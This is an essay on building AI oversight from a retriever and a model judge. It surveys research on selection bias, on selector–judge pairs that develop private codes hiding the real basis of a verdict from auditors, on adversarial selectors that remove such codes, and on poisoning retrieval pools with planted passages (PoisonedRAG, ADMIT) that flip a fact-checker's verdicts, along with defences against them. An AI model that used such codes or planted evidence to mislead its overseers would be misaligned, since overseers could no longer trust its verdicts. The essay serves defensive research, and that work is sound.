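The theory assumes an overseer who understands the selection and reasons correctly about it. Experiments with people suggest that many don't.

Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested the unravelling argument in a simple game. A sender could disclose or withhold a piece of private information, and a receiver had to act on what she was told. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, so the unravelling was incomplete. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough about silence. Senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and were strongly related to how much they withheld.

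The finding about receivers applies when they get no repeated feedback. A person who soon learns what was left out may become more suspicious. Overseers of AI systems are seldom told which passages they missed, and a frozen overseer couldn't learn from that feedback anyway.

Opower, a company that ran energy conservation programmes, provides an example from outside the laboratory. Results from the first 10 trial sites, which the sponsoring company chose, significantly overstated the average effect at the next 101. The trials were randomised and the data were genuine, but the choice of sites was not random. Degan, Li and Xie (2019) cite this case in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, an experiment on selection that tests a 2017 paper with a similar title.

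In their game, a treatment has an even chance of working at each of two sites. A researcher privately learns whether it would work at one of them, then decides where to run the trial. He wants approval, so he should choose the site he knows about if the treatment works there, and the other site if it doesn't. The evaluator sees whether the trial succeeded, but not where it was run. She approves the treatment if she expects its average effect across both sites to be worth the cost.

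If the researcher has no private information, the expected average effect after a success is 3/4, because the tested site has an effect of 1 and the other has an expected effect of 1/2. If the researcher has private information, the test fails only when neither site works, so successes are more common and each is weaker evidence. Both sites work in one case out of four and exactly one works in two, so the expected average effect after a success is (1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2) / (3/4) = 2/3. A naive evaluator still believes it is 3/4. If approval is worthwhile only when the expected average effect exceeds 0.7, she approves after a success and loses on average, while a rational evaluator always refuses.

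Selection can also help the rational evaluator here, because a failure now proves that the treatment works at neither site. Her expected payoff rises from 0.175 to 0.200 when the approval cost is 0.4, but falls from 0.075 to 0.050 when the cost is 0.6.

Participants playing the researcher mostly behaved as the theory predicts, but those playing the evaluator departed from it significantly. In the theory, being able to select evidence sometimes hurts the researcher, because a wary evaluator stops believing him. In the experiment, he always benefited, as one would expect if evaluators discounted the selected evidence too little. Evaluators gained from the selection when they leaned towards approval or were roughly neutral, and lost when they leaned against it, which partly matches the theory. This result is awkward for anyone building an overseer, because selection hurt evaluators with high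 standards, and people usually want high standards for important decisions.

### Model judges fill gaps and overrule evidence they have seen

The most direct evidence that true but selected material can mislead model judges comes from Hu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel*. They tested 14 models on 1,090 rumours from six news events. Each model read a feed of truthful social-media posts, which the researchers' system had selected and arranged to suggest a rumour without asserting it, and then decided whether the feed supported the rumour. Twelve of the 14 models accepted the rumours more than 65% of the time.

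The models made these errors by supplying connections that were not in any post, and they often reported high confidence in their reading. In posts about the attack on the magazine *Charlie Hebdo*, one post placed a police officer at the scene when the attack began, and a later one reported his death. A model concluded that he had been the first victim, which neither post established. In posts about the Sydney café siege, a model took a count of 13 people to be the number of hostages. The problem therefore went beyond weighing three favourable items too heavily, as the naive judge does in the pool-size example.

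Further review did not fix this. Acceptance stayed above 50% when five models voted, and also when a separate judge read their reports together with the original posts. This is unsurprising, since they all worked from the same selection. Acceptance also depended on how much work went into the selector's posts. On the *Charlie Hebdo* rumours, models accepted the claim 26.8% of the time when the posts came from a single prompt, and 77.0% when they came from the full system, which revised its drafts. These results measure only how often models accepted a claim that no single post established. Accepting such a claim is a mistake about the evidence, but the claim may still be true.

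Hu and colleagues also built a monitor that flags a feed when it promotes a claim that no individual post directly supports. Passing the monitor's assessment to the models raised their accuracy by 5.6 to 29.0 percentage points. The monitor helps catch invented connections, but it wouldn't help with the drug trial. The four passages that report a large benefit support the claim directly, and a monitor that reads only the view can't detect that a correction exists.

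Making sure that the correction reaches the judge may not be enough. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave four current judge models claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims labelled by fact-checkers, along with the evidence that annotators had gathered. The judges could answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted or was insufficient. On 150 claims labelled as conflicting, they still declared 21.3% to 48.0% supported or refuted. In an earlier run, a panel of three older models judged the claim that face masks cause a lack of oxygen. The evidence contained a general refutation for healthy people and a qualification about prolonged use by patients with lung disease. The panel read both and declared the claim refuted, with a mean confidence of 0.96.

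These figures come from a prompt that explained the "conflicting" label in detail, told the judges not to treat such cases as pointing in one direction, and gave three worked examples. With a neutral prompt, the rate rose to between 59% and 64%. Better instructions can therefore reduce the problem considerably, but not remove it.

The judges often detected the conflict. In a fresh conversation, Xu asked each model only whether the evidence contained material on both sides. GPT-5.6 Terra answered yes, with quotations, for 29 of the 44 conflicting claims on which it had ruled one way, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so for 28 of 45. The question didn't work reliably enough on the other two models to interpret their answers. When the judges had to list the evidence for and against before ruling, Terra and Sonnet listed opposing items in about two thirds of the cases where they still ruled one way.

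Because the judges saw both sides, the experiment tests what happens after an honest selector has done its job, not whether judges discount a selector. Xu warns that nobody has independently validated the dataset's "conflicting" labels, so some of the one-way rulings may be defensible. Even so, a builder should be careful about combining judges by majority vote. In the panel of older models, 13 of the 27 mistaken one-way rulings with complete votes came from two judges outvoting a third that had declined to pick a side. Labeling a claim "conflicting" whenever any judge voted that way cut mistaken one-way rulings from 18.7% to 10.0% of the conflicting claims, but it also lowered accuracy on one-sided claims from 78% to 67%.

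A judge can also reach a verdict without using the evidence it was given. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* gave two judges only evidence from other claims, and they usually declined to rule. When they did rule, the smaller judge matched the reference label in 27 of 43 cases and the larger one in 17 of 21. The paper does not treat these figures as a clean error rate, because some of the borrowed passages may have been relevant and the models may have remembered the answers. A verdict from memory is hard for a selector to manipulate, but it gives a misleading picture of what the evidence contributed.

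The larger judge was more cautious even when it had the right evidence. It answered that there was not enough information on 151 of 300 claims, against 93 for the smaller judge, and got fewer right overall. This general caution differs from scepticism about selection, which should lead a judge to doubt a favourable view from an interested source but trust the same view from a neutral one.

### Do models discount an interested source?

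The closest test is in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In the first experiment, a model doing a counting task either received another player's answer as deliberate advice or secretly observed it. Like people, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both moved less towards the advice than towards the observed answer, and were more trusting when the two players shared a reward.

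The second experiment used recommendations about finance, real estate and medicine. The recommender ranged from a stranger to someone close to the listener, and stood to gain between $0 and $1,000. Models without extended reasoning adjusted for these differences much as people do, with correlations above 0.9 between their judgements and human ones. Their judgements also matched a mathematical model of rational discounting fairly closely, with correlations above 0.78. Reasoning models had lower correlations with that mathematical model, at 0.32 to 0.72.

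The third experiment replaced these tidy scenarios with 300 real sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlation with the rational model fell below 0.2. The incentive was still there, but other details in the transcripts distracted the models from it. A prompt that drew their attention to the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results substantially. Current models may do better, but the pattern still matters because what a retriever shows the overseer is more like the transcripts than the tidy scenarios. It is usually plain text that doesn't mention what the retriever's developers rewarded.

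These experiments also concern a person who recommends something, whereas a selector only decides what to show. A builder can test that case with the pool-size example. The builder would give the judge three supporting passages and the probabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, then tell it in one condition that the passages are a random draw and in another that a party who wants approval picked them from 20. The right answers are 84% and 50%, respectively. Intermediate pool sizes would show whether the judge lowers its estimate by the right amount or just lowers it somewhat whenever it is told the passages were selected. A condition in which the selector was looking for refutations would show whether the judge can also become more confident.

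A judge that passes has shown that it can use a description of the selector, but the builder still has to provide an accurate one. This is easy for a fixed rule such as "the five passages most similar to the claim". But a retriever trained on the judge's scores may follow a rule that nobody has written down, and a description written before training can lead even a competent judge to make the wrong correction. Adding a second selector with the opposite incentive relies less on an accurate description, because the second selector has an incentive to show what the first left out.

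## Rule out a private code between selector and overseer

A judge that trains alongside the retriever can learn the selection rule from experience, so it doesn't need a written description. But training together also lets the two components develop a private code, in which the retriever's choice of passages signals the verdict regardless of their content.

Suppose a developer trains the retriever and the judge on reports whose errors are known, and rewards both for correct verdicts. The retriever processes all 200 passages and can often tell whether a report is right. It could then show five passages about dosage when the report is right and five about packaging when it is wrong, and the judge could learn to accept reports shown with dosage passages and reject those shown with packaging passages. The verdicts may be very accurate, but the judge no longer checks the reports itself and will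 repeat any mistake the retriever makes. A person who audits a verdict by reading the five passages will find nothing in them about hospital admissions.

A private code can develop only if the selector and the overseer are both learning, because a frozen overseer can't pick up a new convention. A selector can still exploit quirks that a frozen overseer already has. Some current systems train both sides. *Rethinking the Reranker* (2026) describes a selector that learns to pick evidence that helps a generator, the model that writes the answer, reason well, and a generator that learns to answer from those picks. The stated aim is to avoid "trivial shortcuts", and the selector's training leaves out questions that the generator always or never gets right. That filter makes the reward more informative, but it can't detect a code, since a working code would also produce right answers to difficult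 questions.

### How one pixel can carry the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, found such codes in methods meant to explain predictions. In these methods, a selector sees the whole input and picks the few features that matter most, such as certain pixels in an image. A second model, the predictor, must name the right class from those features alone. Developers train the two models together and present the selected features as the reason for the prediction.

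On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, the L2X method gave the predictor only one of each image's 784 pixels. The predictor still identified the digit correctly 96.0% of the time, compared with 97.8% for a model that saw the whole image. One pixel's brightness can't distinguish ten digits. The selector had recognised the digit and encoded it in the pixel's position.

The training objective allows this. L2X and a similar method called INVASE both maximise a version of

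E[ log q(y | m(x, s)) − λR(s) ]

Here x is the whole input, y is the right class, s is the selection and m(x, s) is the input with everything else masked. The first term is high when the predictor gives the right class a high probability q. R(s) grows with the number of features shown, and λ sets how heavily each one is penalized. L2X fixes the number in advance instead of penalizing it. Nothing in the formula requires the selected features to mean anything to a reader who wasn't part of the training.

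Lemma 1 in the paper proves that if the input fully determines the class, and there are at least as many features as classes, the best possible pair under this objective shows at most one feature. The predictor can see which features are visible, so each possible selection can stand for a class. With D features there are D ways to show exactly one, which is enough for K classes whenever K ≤ D. A pair that uses this code makes no mistakes. A pair that shows more features can't be more accurate and incurs a larger penalty, so it scores lower. A further lemma covers uncertain classes, where different selections can stand for different sets of probabilities.

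By the same count, a retriever has plenty of room for a code. It can choose five passages out of 200 in 2.5 billion ways, which could carry 31 bits, and an accept-or-reject verdict needs only one. But a code is probably harder to learn with passages than with pixels, because pixel positions are the same in every image while each report comes with its own passages. The code would have to use something that recurs across reports, such as the passages' topic, length or order.

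The second failure is less blatant and perhaps more likely in practice. Sometimes one feature determines which rule applies, and others are the inputs to that rule. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. In a patient with chest pain, a heart scan best indicates the risk of death if troponin is abnormal, while a chest X-ray may be more useful if it is normal. A selector can read the troponin value and show only the appropriate image, because the predictor can infer whether troponin was abnormal from which image it receives. Their Lemma 2 proves that omitting the deciding feature scores better under the joint objective whenever each rule uses a different set of features and the objective penalizes every extra feature.

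In the drug example, a passage might state that the trial enrolled only patients over 70, and that fact would determine which of two published results bears on the claim. A retriever could use this passage to find the right result but leave the passage out of the judge's view. Every passage in the view would be relevant, so an auditor would have little reason to suspect that one was missing.

Jethani and colleagues tested this on three artificial datasets in which the sign of one input decides which formula produces the label. According to the theory, L2X and INVASE should never show that input, but L2X showed it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%. The researchers attribute the difference to incomplete training and, for L2X, a limit that allowed more features than needed.

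### Score the selector with an evaluator that never learned the code

The repair relies on a second evaluator that has never trained on the selector's choices. Jethani and colleagues call it EVAL-X and build it as follows:

1. Take labelled examples and flip a coin for each feature of each example to decide whether to hide it.
2. Train a new evaluator to predict the class from whatever is left.
3. Give the trained evaluator the selector's choices and measure its accuracy on them.

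The coin flips don't depend on the class, so the pattern of gaps carries no information about it and the evaluator can learn only from the visible content. With ideal training, the evaluator would give the true probability of each class given any subset of features.

The same idea can be used to train a selector. In REAL-X, the predictor learns from random subsets, while the selector learns to choose features that this predictor can use. The predictor never updates on the selector's choices, so it cannot learn their code. To check that any improvement came from this separation, the paper also introduces BASE-X, which uses the same optimisation method but trains the predictor and selector together. The results on digits were as follows.

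| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy fell to about chance for ten digits, as expected if its pixel meant nothing outside the code. But a drop doesn't always indicate a code. INVASE seems to have trained badly and picked much the same pixels for every digit, so its views may just have been poor. Either result gives an overseer reason not to trust the selected view.

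REAL-X also showed the deciding input in every case on the artificial datasets. In exchange, it selected more irrelevant features, which made up 10.7% of its selections on the first dataset, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. This is a small drawback if the view has to justify the verdict.

On chest X-rays where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, L2X's accuracy fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, close to chance on a roughly balanced dataset. Two radiologists also ranked the four methods on 50 of the X-rays by whether the selected regions gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, where 1 is best, and L2X came last at 3.57.

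A builder could easily get this test wrong by training a fresh judge on the retriever's selections and checking whether it does well. That judge would learn the code from the selections, and the retriever would pass the test. Jethani and colleagues criticize ROAR, an earlier evaluation method that retrains a model on the masked inputs, for the same flaw.

EVAL-X also has a weakness. In *Explainability as statistical inference*, Senetaire, Garreau and colleagues (2023) point out that a hidden pixel has to be replaced with some value, and that REAL-X's experiments always used zero. A predictor given such inputs has to learn a function with sudden jumps, which neural networks approximate badly. If the predictor is badly trained, the selection may not be meaningful. Senetaire and colleagues instead replaced the hidden pixels with several plausible samples. One of their tests placed a handwritten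 digit beside a picture of clothing and asked only for the digit. When the selector could show about 10% of the pixels, their method picked fewer from the clothing than REAL-X did.

This problem should be milder for a retriever, because a passage can be left out without being replaced. The harder problem is that random views of five passages will rarely contain anything useful. If six of the 200 passages concern hospital admissions, only 14% of random views will include at least one of them, and the evaluator will get little training on the evidence that matters. A builder could draw the random views from the top 20 passages of an off-the-shelf retriever. If all six are in the top 20, 87% of the views will include at least one.

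However the builder draws them, the draw must not depend on the correct verdict. The evaluator also needs labelled reports for training, which are expensive to produce.

### Add a hostile selector that can use the code

Another way to break a private code is to let an opponent exploit it. The idea comes from work on text classifiers, whose history Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2024) recount in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*. In 2016, Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola trained a selector to pick words from a document and a classifier to label the document from those words, which were meant to explain the label. Yu and colleagues noted in 2019 that the selector and classifier can cooperate to reach high accuracy with uninformative words.

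Yu's group proposed giving the leftover words to a second classifier, which also tries to predict the label. If it succeeds, the selector has left informative words behind. Wäldchen and colleagues give a counterexample with four film reviews, where the selector includes the word "The" in its excerpt to signal that the meaning of "good" or "bad" is reversed. Each excerpt occurs once in a positive review and once in a negative one, so its presence alone doesn't indicate the label. The first classifier still labels every review correctly, while the second does no better than chance on the leftover words.

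Chang and colleagues, also in 2019, added a hostile selector instead, and Wäldchen and colleagues develop this version. A helpful selector called Merlin picks features to get the right class accepted, while a hostile one called Morgana picks features from the same input to get a wrong class accepted. The classifier, Arthur, receives one selection at a time, is not told which selector made it, and may answer "don't know".

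Their introductory example uses pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Without the hostile selector, the helpful selector can show the sea whenever the picture contains a boat and the sky whenever it contains an island. The classifier learns the code and gets everything right. Once the hostile selector joins, it can show the sky from a boat picture, and the classifier answers "island". To avoid such mistakes, the classifier learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. The helpful selector's code then earns no reward, so it learns to show the boat or the island itself, which the hostile selector can't find in a picture of the other class.

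Two numbers describe how well this works. Completeness is how often the classifier gives the right class when the helpful selector chooses the view. Soundness is how often it avoids giving a wrong class when the hostile selector chooses, including when it answers "don't know". Each number is the score for whichever class does worse, so good results on one class can't hide failures on the other. A builder can measure both on held-out examples with known labels.

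### What the two numbers guarantee

The paper's min-max theorem connects these failures to the content of the view. A case counts as a failure if the helpful selector can't get the right class accepted or the hostile one can get the wrong class accepted. Let ε be the share of cases that fail when the best possible classifier faces the best possible hostile selector. Under the theorem, one can set aside a share ε of the cases so that the helpful selector's views fully determine the class in the rest.

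Suppose that, after removing the failures, a view from a boat picture also fits inside one of the remaining island pictures. The classifier labels that view "boat", so the hostile selector could show it from the island picture and get a wrong answer. That would make the island picture a failure, so it would already have been removed, a contradiction.

The words "in all the others" weaken this result more than one might expect. The paper gives an example with 14 images in two classes. Class A has six images with one fish each, all different, and one image with six different fruits. Class B has six images with one of those fruits each and one image with all six fish. The helpful selector shows a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever it can, and the classifier answers A for a fish and B for a fruit. This fails only on the two images with six objects, so ε is 1/7. Yet each fish appears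 in one image of each class, so seeing it leaves the two classes equally likely.

Outside the crowded images, every fish indicates class A, as the theorem requires. With 99 fish and 99 fruits, the failure rate would be only 1%, but each item would still provide no evidence of the class over the full set of images. The hostile selector can't exploit the code more often because all the fish it could use are in one image.

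Wäldchen and colleagues call this imbalance asymmetric feature correlation and measure it with a number κ, which is 6 for the original images. They use it to bound the precision of the helpful selector's views. To find the precision of a view, one takes every case that contains the same items and asks how many have the same class as the original. If ε_c and ε_s are the failure rates for completeness and soundness, and the classes are equally common, then

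average precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − kε_s / (1 − ε_c + kε_s), with k = κ/α

The number α is the hostile selector's success rate relative to the helpful selector's, measured on cases that contain a view the helpful selector has used to convince the classifier. If completeness and soundness are both 90% and k is 1, precision is at least 80%. If k is 6, the bound falls to 50%, which is no better than chance in a balanced two-class problem. A k of 6 could come from correlated features, as with the fish, or from a hostile selector that succeeds one sixth as often as the helpful one.

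Nobody can calculate κ for most real datasets. The paper proves that κ can't exceed the number of different views that one case allows, but when the selector picks five passages out of 200, that ceiling is about 2.5 billion, which makes the bound useless. It conjectures that a helpful selector would find it computationally hard to discover a set of features with a large κ, but leaves the question open.

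### Tests on digits and census records

Images of digits are simple enough that the same small selection of pixels turns up in many of them, so the bound can be checked directly. Wäldchen and colleagues tested 2 against 4 and 6 against 9. One selection from a 4 occurred in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 occurred in 16, all 2s. Measured precision was always above the calculated bound, and close to it when the selectors could show many pixels. When they could show very few, the bound fell sharply, partly because the classifier tended to fail on one of the two digits.

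They also trained the helpful selector and the classifier without the hostile selector, on the digits 1 to 5. Errors stayed rare even when the selected pixels had become uninformative, which shows that the pair was using a code. With the hostile selector present and soundness above 95%, the measured amount of coded information went to zero. The classifier also made more errors when the selectors could show only a few pixels, which is correct because a few pixels don't identify a digit.

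An experiment on census records is closer to what the builder of an oversight system should worry about, because the selector had an incentive to hide information. The classifier had to accept only men. The selector could show it one item from each record and was penalized for showing the person's sex. Without an opponent, the selector showed education for men and working hours for women, and the classifier successfully discriminated by sex. To an auditor, the decisions would have appeared to be based on education and working hours.

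When the researchers required soundness of at least 90%, the selector went back to showing sex and incurred the penalty. When they raised the penalty, it hid sex again, but accuracy fell to 45%, close to chance. So the pair could not discriminate while hiding the reason.

The experiment gave such a clean result only because the researchers had removed marital status and household relationship, which correlate strongly with sex. When they put these back, the pair still reached 71% without showing sex, mostly by using household relationship. This doesn't contradict the theory, because household relationship is real evidence about a person's sex. A hostile selector can remove a code that exists only in the choice of items, but not correlations already in the data.

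### How far this carries over to an overseer

The theory covers two classes and requires each case to have one definite right answer. The question of whether a long report is adequately supported may not have one. The experiments used small images and records with about a dozen fields. Training three components against one another can be unstable, although according to the paper, the bound applies to any snapshot from training that scores well.

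The most serious limitation is the strength of the hostile selector. When it picks seven of the 14 fields in a census record, it can try all 3,432 possible views. When it picks five passages out of 200, trying every view would mean running the judge 2.5 billion times per report. A builder then has to rely on a search that covers only some of the views, and high soundness may mean only that the search was weak. Wäldchen and colleagues recommend making the hostile search at least as powerful as the helpful one, for instance by giving it more steps or starting points. Even this can fail, and they describe artificial data on which the helpful selector's task is easy but the hostile selector would have to solve a problem with no known efficient method.

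The judge must also assess each view separately. The paper gives a counterexample for debate, in which the judge sees both sides' selections together. The classifier and the helpful selector can then reach perfect accuracy with items that are uninformative on their own, because the combination of items identifies the case. A judge may well benefit from seeing both sides of a debate, but the precision bound doesn't apply in that setting.

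Several groups have since extended the approach. In *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), the two selectors choose among higher-level concepts that a model has extracted from the input. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) places the approach in a broader family of protocols between a weak trusted verifier and strong untrusted provers, and tests some of them with language models that validate code.

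Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) developed the extension closest to the drug example. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, they applied the method to retrieval-augmented generation, training language models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions from a retrieved text. Each model saw three unlabelled versions of the text. One was the original. In the second, a helpful procedure hid 60% of the text to make the right answer as likely as possible. In the third, a hostile procedure hid 60% to make a wrong answer likely, and training rewarded either the right answer or a refusal.

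The table gives the range of soundness across the three models on three sets of questions, counting only questions that a model answered correctly from the full text.

| Questions | Before training | After ordinary fine-tuning | After training with both procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 83–92% | 78–84% | 96–98% |
| HotpotQA | 35–51% | 24–28% | 90–92% |
| TriviaQA | 62–95% | 91–95% | 85–93% |

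The gain on HotpotQA is very large. Its questions require combining two pieces of text, and ordinary fine-tuning had taught the models to answer even when one was missing. Completeness fell from 98–99% to 90–94%, while accuracy on the full text stayed within three points of ordinary fine-tuning. On TriviaQA, no model had higher soundness than after ordinary fine-tuning, and one fell from 92% to 85%. These results fit poorly with the paper's summary, which reports consistent improvement.

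Deiseroth and colleagues also calculate how much information about the answer the visible text is guaranteed to contain. Their formula is the precision bound with k set to 1, so it assumes that the fish-and-fruit problem doesn't arise and that the hostile selector isn't weak. Their hostile selector may well be weak, because it tests the effect of hiding each sentence or word separately and then hides the highest-scoring ones together. This can miss combinations that mislead only when hidden together. Both selection procedures are also fixed searches, so the experiment doesn't show whether a learned retriever would develop a code with its judge, or whether this training would remove it.

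A judge that has learned to rely on the content of its view can also be misled when that content is false. Deiseroth and colleagues acknowledge that their model will treat any misinformation in the source documents as proof.

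## Check what outsiders can put in front of a retriever

Outsiders who can add documents to the pool can also add false ones. Someone who wants the drug report approved could publish a page claiming that a later analysis confirmed the original figure. Security researchers call this poisoning. It differs from the selection problems discussed so far because the view contains text that someone wrote to deceive.

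### How a planted passage reaches the judge and moves the verdict

A dense retriever ranks passages by comparing vectors, which are long lists of numbers. One neural network turns the claim or question Q into a vector f_Q(Q). Another, or sometimes the same one, turns each text T in the pool into a vector f_T(T). The score of a text is

S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

where Sim is usually the dot product of the two vectors or the cosine of the angle between them. The retriever returns the k texts with the highest scores. The formula has no term for whether a text is true or who wrote it.

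Suppose the judge sees the five highest-scoring passages, and the fifth scores 0.71. A new passage that scores 0.72 replaces it. Planting text therefore both adds false evidence and removes a genuine passage, which could be the correction to the drug trial.

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) sets out two conditions for such an attack. The retriever must fetch the planted passage, and the passage must lead the model to the attacker's answer. The two can conflict, because a passage that only repeats the question would score very well with the retriever but wouldn't lead the model to that answer.

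The PoisonedRAG attack is now mainly of historical interest, but most later work starts from it. On Natural Questions, a standard set of questions with a pool of 2,681,468 clean texts, it succeeded 97% of the time with five planted texts per question, even though the attackers couldn't see the pool or query the retriever. The size of the pool gave little protection because a planted text competes only with the few texts closest to the question.

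How easily outsiders can plant text depends on the source. Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. An AI agent that can write to a wiki or website that the judge's retriever searches has similar access, and it also knows which claims it wants the judge to accept.

Bad pages have reached users through live AI search. In *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) mention that Google's AI Overview suggested putting glue on pizza, which they attribute to unreliable content on indexed pages. This is not an example of deliberate manipulation. The success rates below come from experiments on test collections, so they don't measure how often attackers succeed against commercial search products.

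### Fact-checkers that also see genuine evidence

The attack closest to AI oversight, *ADMIT*, targets a fact-checker. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked whether an attack still works when credible evidence appears beside the planted passages. In the first PoisonedRAG experiments, planted texts could fill most or all of the view, which left the model little basis for rejecting them.

The fact-checkers retrieve passages about a claim, return "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information", and justify the verdict. The researchers used four benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, climate change and health, with pools of about 5,000 to 5.4 million passages. From each benchmark they took 100 claims that GPT-4o had judged correctly from clean evidence, and tried to reverse the verdicts. The attacker knew the claim and could search the web, but couldn't see the fact-checker or remove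 anything from its pool.

The researchers prepared the planted passages using GPT-4o as a stand-in for the target model, then tested the same passages on 11 models. With five planted passages per claim, the attack's average success rate was 86% when the fact-checker retrieved five passages and 75% when it retrieved ten, at least half of which were genuine.

The next table shows how success grew with the number of planted passages when the fact-checker retrieved ten passages. Each figure is an average over the four benchmarks.

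| Fact-checker | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38% | 54% | 61% | 64% | 68% |
| o1-mini | 48% | 55% | 62% | 62% | 63% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 53% | 67% | 71% | 73% | 78% |

For all three models, one passage achieves more than half the success rate of five. Limiting how many documents each source can contribute would therefore help less than a builder might hope.

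Planting a fifth passage helps the attacker much more when the retriever returns five passages than when it returns ten. On the science benchmark, with five retrieved, success against GPT-4o rose from 56% with four planted passages to 95% with five, which could fill all five places. With ten retrieved, the fifth planted passage raised success only from 75% to 82%. This is a reason to give the judge more passages than it needs, even though extra text can distract a small model.

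Getting planted passages retrieved was easier than changing a model's verdict. When the retriever returned ten passages, it found at least 99% of the planted passages for ADMIT and for two earlier attacks, but the attacks' success rates differed considerably because some attacks' passages held up better against the genuine evidence. In one case, three models were given the claim "Tuvalu sea level isn't rising" and the same planted passage about a leaked ministry report. Llama 3.3 based its verdict on the report, while GPT-4o and o1-mini mentioned the report but based their verdicts on the genuine evidence of rising seas.

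The attack also worked more often when the model could establish less without the attacker's help. Wu and colleagues sorted a separate group of general-knowledge claims by GPT-4o's verdicts before the attack. The attack worked 52% of the time when GPT-4o had been right both from memory and with clean evidence, and 98% of the time when it had answered "not enough information" in both cases. This is a problem for oversight because people most need a checker for claims that are hard to settle.

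A fact-checking agent that wrote its own search queries and searched repeatedly still retrieved at least 98% of the planted passages, and attacks with five planted passages per claim succeeded 88% to 94% of the time. The justifications gave an auditor little warning, because in every successful attack they stated the wrong verdict. A few contradicted themselves. In one, o1-mini ruled a claim refuted even though its justification agreed with the genuine evidence and rejected the planted passage. Separately checking whether the justification supports the verdict might catch such cases.

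The experiment has limits. The attacker knew each claim in advance, whereas an outsider would have to guess what an AI-written report would assert. The fact-checkers also judged only text, while real ones may consider the publisher and the date. The models are no longer current, though newer ones aren't immune. In *Semantic Chameleon*, Thornton (2026) showed five models planted documents with harmful instructions and found success rates from 46.7% for GPT-5.3 to 93.3% for Llama 4. He used only 15 scenarios per model and placed the documents directly in the view, so his figures measure the effect on the model but not the difficulty of getting the documents retrieved.

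### Ordinary retrieval steps stop some attacks

Most working systems cut documents into chunks before ranking them by vector similarity, and many then use a reranker, a slower model that reads the question together with each candidate and reorders the list. Chunking can separate the part of a planted document that gets it retrieved from the part that misleads. *Confundo* (2026) points out that researchers often tested earlier attacks on documents too short for chunking to matter.

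Nie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, ran several attacks with and without these steps. On Natural Questions with GPT-4o, adding chunking and reranking cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 88.2% to 13.25%, and a stronger attack's from 94.33% to 32.16%. They then designed an attack for the full pipeline, which succeeded 92.19% of the time.

A reranker can help even if its developers never trained it against attacks. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, fine-tuned one on ordinary documents only. Before reranking, they appended the target question to every candidate, so planted passages that already contained the question lost their advantage.

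| Attack on Natural Questions | Success without reranker | Success with reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 67.2% | 2.4% |
| CorruptRAG, one variant | 85.8% | 3.0% |
| PoisonedRAG | 72.6% | 34.8% |
| Plain misinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% |

The reranker also raised accuracy on clean questions from 33.4% to 37.4%, so there is little reason to leave it out. But it worked best against passages that relied on tricks to get retrieved, and it reduced the success of plain misinformation by only about a quarter. An attack that Yang and colleagues adapted to the reranker was again highly effective, even with a single planted document.

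Other results also show partial protection. In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), planted passages reached the top ten 84.6% of the time without reranking and 73.2% with it. Adding hybrid search, which combines vector similarity with keyword matching, lowered the rate to 67.3%. Reranking added 100 to 200 milliseconds per query. Thornton found that hybrid search cut the success rate of one class of attack from 38% to zero in 50 attempts, but attacks that targeted both kinds of search succeeded 20% to 44% of the time.

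These steps take little effort and stop attackers who reuse published methods. But a builder can't use an old attack's low success rate to estimate the risk from someone who has studied the pipeline.

### What a success rate leaves out

Researchers count attack success rate in different ways, and a response counted as a successful attack may still contain the right answer. Nie and colleagues reported that, without chunking or reranking, PoisonedRAG had a success rate of 88.2% against GPT-4o, yet the right answer appeared in 32.6% of responses. If both figures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses counted as both correct and successfully attacked.

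Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, propose a more informative test. They record four answers to each question, with and without planted passages, each with and without the defence, and keep the model and the attacker's target the same. The table gives one of their results, for Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA questions, with one planted passage per question and their adaptation of TrustRAG as the defence. Each figure is the number of answers out of 100 that contained the attacker's target.

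| Pool | Without defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| With planted passages | 60 | 60 |

An answer can contain the target without an attack, for example because the model made the same mistake anyway. Comparing matched answers shows that the defence removed the target from 20 answers and introduced it into 20 others, which is why the bottom row shows no net effect. If a report counted only blocked attacks, the defence would appear to have stopped a third of the attacks.

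Dahal and Xiong write the net reduction under attack as N, the share prevented minus the share introduced. Here that is 20 − 20 = 0 percentage points. H is the increase on the clean pool, or 29 − 17 = 12. One could also ask how much the attack adds in each column and subtract:

(60 − 17) − (60 − 29) = 43 − 31 = 12

This always equals N + H. The apparent 12-point improvement comes entirely from the defence making answers on the clean pool worse, so the comparison is useful only if N and H appear beside it.

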